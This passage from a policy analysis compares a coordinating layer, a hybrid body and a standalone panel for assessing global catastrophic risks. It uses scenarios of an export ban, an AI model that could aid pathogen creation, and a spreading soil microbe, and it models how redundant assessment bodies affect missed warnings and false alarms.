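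The most useful finding might be that export bans would cause more deaths than the cold itself, but governments planning such bans would want to remove it. In the standalone panel, 20 of them could do so at full turnout. FAO and WMO would not have to hold a vote, but their staff might hesitate to criticise member governments by name.

### A pathogen designed with AI

Suppose a company tests a new AI model and finds, before any outbreak, that the model can guide untrained people through most of the steps needed to make a dangerous virus. None of the three options could force the company to tell anyone. A government institute that tests AI models might discover the problem independently, but international experts would probably have to wait for the company or the institute to publish.

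With a coordinating layer, the UN AI Panel could write a brief on the model in about three months, and no government could veto it. The biology would be harder to cover. Research institutes and science academies already review new developments for the biological weapons treaty, although Rhodes and Kemp note that such reviews can lack the legitimacy of a formal process. The coordinator could ask one of these academies for a companion report, but it would then have two reports from groups that had made different assumptions.

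A hybrid's own biosecurity experts could work with the AI panel and perhaps publish one report in three to six months. The standalone panel could cover the whole chain from the laboratory to the food supply, but its findings on the model would be out of date before they appeared.

Two reports that are harmless separately could be dangerous together, for example if one identified the hardest laboratory step and the other described how AI helps with that kind of step. It would then be useful if somebody could block part of a report. Under a coordinating layer, each body would check only its own text. A hybrid could give one editor the authority to check both. A standalone panel would vote too late, after the draft had circulated widely.

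Which body would have to respond depends on who might make the virus. WHO's emergency committees advise on outbreaks, so they would have little to do before one began. A 2004 Security Council resolution covers the spread of biological, chemical and nuclear weapons to non-state groups, so a report about terrorists would at least have an obvious audience. A report about a government's weapons programme would be harder to follow up, because the biological weapons treaty has no system for checking whether its members comply. Attempts to negotiate one failed in the early 2000s, as Rhodes and Kemp describe. The UN AI Panel could not help with that report either, because its mandate excludes military uses.

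### A hazard on nobody's list

The third case has to be imaginary, because any real hazard people can name is probably on somebody's list already. Rhodes and Kemp suggest where to look for an unlisted hazard. WHO's scale of biological risks runs from natural outbreaks through accidents to deliberate misuse, and they add a category for well-intentioned actions that cause harm, such as releasing an organism to control a pest without understanding its effects.

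Suppose farmers in several countries buy a soil microbe that helps crops absorb nitrogen. After five years it is spreading on its own and damaging the roots of wheat and rice. Farmers and agronomists would notice the damage first, in scattered places, and might blame the weather. All three options depend on published research, so they would all start late.

With a coordinating layer, the most likely failure is that each body would leave the microbe to another. FAO deals with crops and IPBES with ecosystems, but neither would have planned or budgeted for an assessment of it. The IPBES plenary is taking about a year and a half just to choose one additional report. An assessment of the microbe would not happen unless someone volunteered, even if nobody blocked it.

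A hybrid could offer the subject to both bodies and take it on if neither accepted within six months. Writing the report would take another year, so governments would have it after about 18 months. The delay would be shorter if the hybrid could start collecting evidence while it waited.

No existing body is responsible for this hazard, but the standalone panel might not be able to assess it either. Bressler and Alstott's mandate would require the panel's board to argue, before anyone had assessed the microbe, that it could bring down civilisation. A small minority of governments could then block the work from starting, perhaps including those of the countries that sell the product. The founders could avoid this by letting the panel spend a small share of its budget on preliminary studies without a vote.

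### When are three bodies better than one?

People usually argue for several bodies because one may catch what another misses. Cihon and colleagues similarly argue that a dispersed system fails completely only if all its parts fail at once. Suppose three bodies each miss 30% of warnings, independently of one another. The chance that all three miss the same warning is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7%, compared with 30% for a single panel as good as each of them.

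The three bodies lose this advantage if the hazard lies outside all their mandates, as the soil microbe might. They would then always miss it, while a panel with a broad mandate would still have a 70% chance of catching it. If every hazard fell within either all three mandates or none, the three bodies would catch more hazards than the panel only if their mandates covered more than about 72% of hazards.

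Existing bodies are further from the ideal than this, because their mandates hardly overlap. If radiation experts miss a warning about radiation, the asteroid network will not catch it. The 2.7% figure is therefore weak support for coordinating the present bodies. It better supports letting two groups assess the same hazard, as the UN AI Panel and the International AI Safety Report do.

Even then, the groups may not be independent. *On the Limitations of Redundancies in the Improvement of System Reliability* (Paté‐Cornell, Dillon and Guikema, 2004) explains that backup components in engineered systems rarely fail independently, for example because the same outside forces act on all of them. A backup generally still reduces the chance of failure, but by less than managers expect.

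Assessment bodies could share a weakness if they all rely on the same company's test results or the same climate model. Suppose that source fails to reveal the danger 20% of the time, and each of the three bodies misses 30% of warnings in total. The chance that all three miss a warning is then about 20%. If all their mistakes come from the shared source, the chance is 30%, the same as for a single panel.

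Extra bodies could also make each other less careful. The political scientist Scott Sagan argued that adding guards at a nuclear site can reduce its security, because the guards may share a weakness, leave the work to each other, or encourage the site's managers to take more risks. *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) simulated a simple security system and found support for two of the three effects. But *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn, 2004) pointed out that there was no public data on how strong these effects are, and that the results depend heavily on the model.

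The results for assessment bodies differ widely between the same models. In Sagan's example, each extra guard takes 15 percentage points off every guard's effectiveness. If the same happened to assessment bodies that each catch 70% of warnings alone, three bodies would together miss about 22% of warnings and four would miss 32%, more than the 30% missed by one. In one of Bunn's alternatives, each addition reduces everyone's effectiveness by only a twentieth. Three bodies would then miss 5%, and a fourth would lower that further.

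More bodies also produce more false alarms. If each raises a false alarm in 5% of quiet years, at least one of the three will do so in about 14%. A coordinator could cut false alarms to less than 1% by waiting for two bodies to agree before it issued a warning. But it would then miss 22% of real hazards instead of 2.7%, losing most of the benefit of having three bodies. It would be safer to publish a single body's warning with a clear note that the others disagree.

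### Comparing the options

The table lists the two versions of the standalone panel separately because a plenary affects almost every column. All the entries except the costs are judgements.

| Option | Interactions | Speed | Independence | Legitimacy | Cost a year | Ease of reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinating layer | Poor, unless agencies sponsor a joint report | Months, or never without a sponsor | Depends on the sponsors | Borrowed from existing bodies | $0.3–0.7 million | Easy |
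| Hybrid | Good on the few it studies | Months if prepared, otherwise a year or more | Fairly high, if donors do not choose the subjects | Moderate | $1.4–3 million | Fairly easy |
| Standalone panel of independent experts | Good on a wider range | Months for a brief, a year or more for a full report | High | Moderate, and governments may ignore it | About $4 million | Possible at a scheduled review |
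| Standalone panel with a plenary | Good, unless governments delete the findings | 18 months or more, after years of founding talks | Limited | Highest | $10–12 million | Hard |

The weight each column deserves depends on the case. Speed would matter a great deal after the eruption, but much less for a report written ten years earlier. Independence would matter most where a finding embarrassed powerful governments. A plenary would be most useful if governments had to share the cost of a food reserve, because they would find it harder to dispute an estimate they had approved. No option does well at settling who must respond, because that depends on treaties and agencies outside the assessment body.

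The coordinating layer's low cost can also be misleading, because if the layer failed to find a sponsor for the soil microbe, governments would have saved perhaps $2 million a year but learned nothing about the danger.

### Should governments start small?

Governments could begin with a coordinating forum and add experts later. They would find out which gaps the existing bodies can fill before paying anyone else to do it, and could close the forum cheaply if it achieved nothing. This fits the advice of Cihon and colleagues, who recommend watching whether institutions contradict each other, actively work together, and fill gaps without prompting. They also suggest adding functions in modules, renegotiating periodically and setting expiry dates, so that an institution can change without collapsing.

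Loose arrangements can grow into a central one, as happened in world trade when a general agreement on tariffs and many narrower treaties merged into the World Trade Organization. But this took decades, which may be too long to wait for an assessment of engineered pathogens.

Another danger is that a weak first step removes the pressure for a stronger one, because officials could point to the forum when asked what they were doing about catastrophic risk. Biermann, van Driel and colleagues, in *Governance Fragmentation*, review later research that partly supports this worry. They cite the political scientist Radoslav Dimitrov, who argued that governments had created hollow institutions for forests as "decoys", to appear to act without accepting real controls. They also report that attempts to reduce fragmentation in environmental governance, often through new coordinating institutions, have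 increased it. In 1972 governments asked UNEP to coordinate other bodies' environmental work but gave it no authority to direct them, and the number of environmental agreements has since grown from about 200 to more than 1,000.

The history of science panels gives mixed evidence on whether improving existing arrangements makes governments less likely to create a new panel. Coordination among the biodiversity treaties and among the chemicals treaties did not stop governments from creating a panel on each subject. For pandemics, improving existing arrangements may have reduced support for a panel, since governments strengthened the existing health regulations and then left a science panel out of the Pandemic Agreement. But the negotiators had other reasons to drop the panel, so the stronger regulations may have made no difference.

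A strong first step can also prevent later improvement. Cihon and colleagues warn that an ineffective central institution that survives could block better ones, and that a very public failure could discredit later proposals. A standalone panel that spent five years arguing about procedure would be harder to replace than a forum of chairs, because it would have staff, members and a budget to defend.

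Governments could reduce the risk of getting stuck at the first stage by agreeing on the second in advance. For example, the founding document could list ten subjects that no body assesses. If the coordinator had not found an assessor for at least five of them within three years, it would have to hire its own experts. Donors would pledge the additional money at the beginning, roughly $1 million to $2.3 million a year on the estimates in the table, so that the change did not depend on new fundraising. Someone outside the member bodies would have to count how many subjects are covered, since an agency might claim to cover a subject after writing only a paragraph about it.
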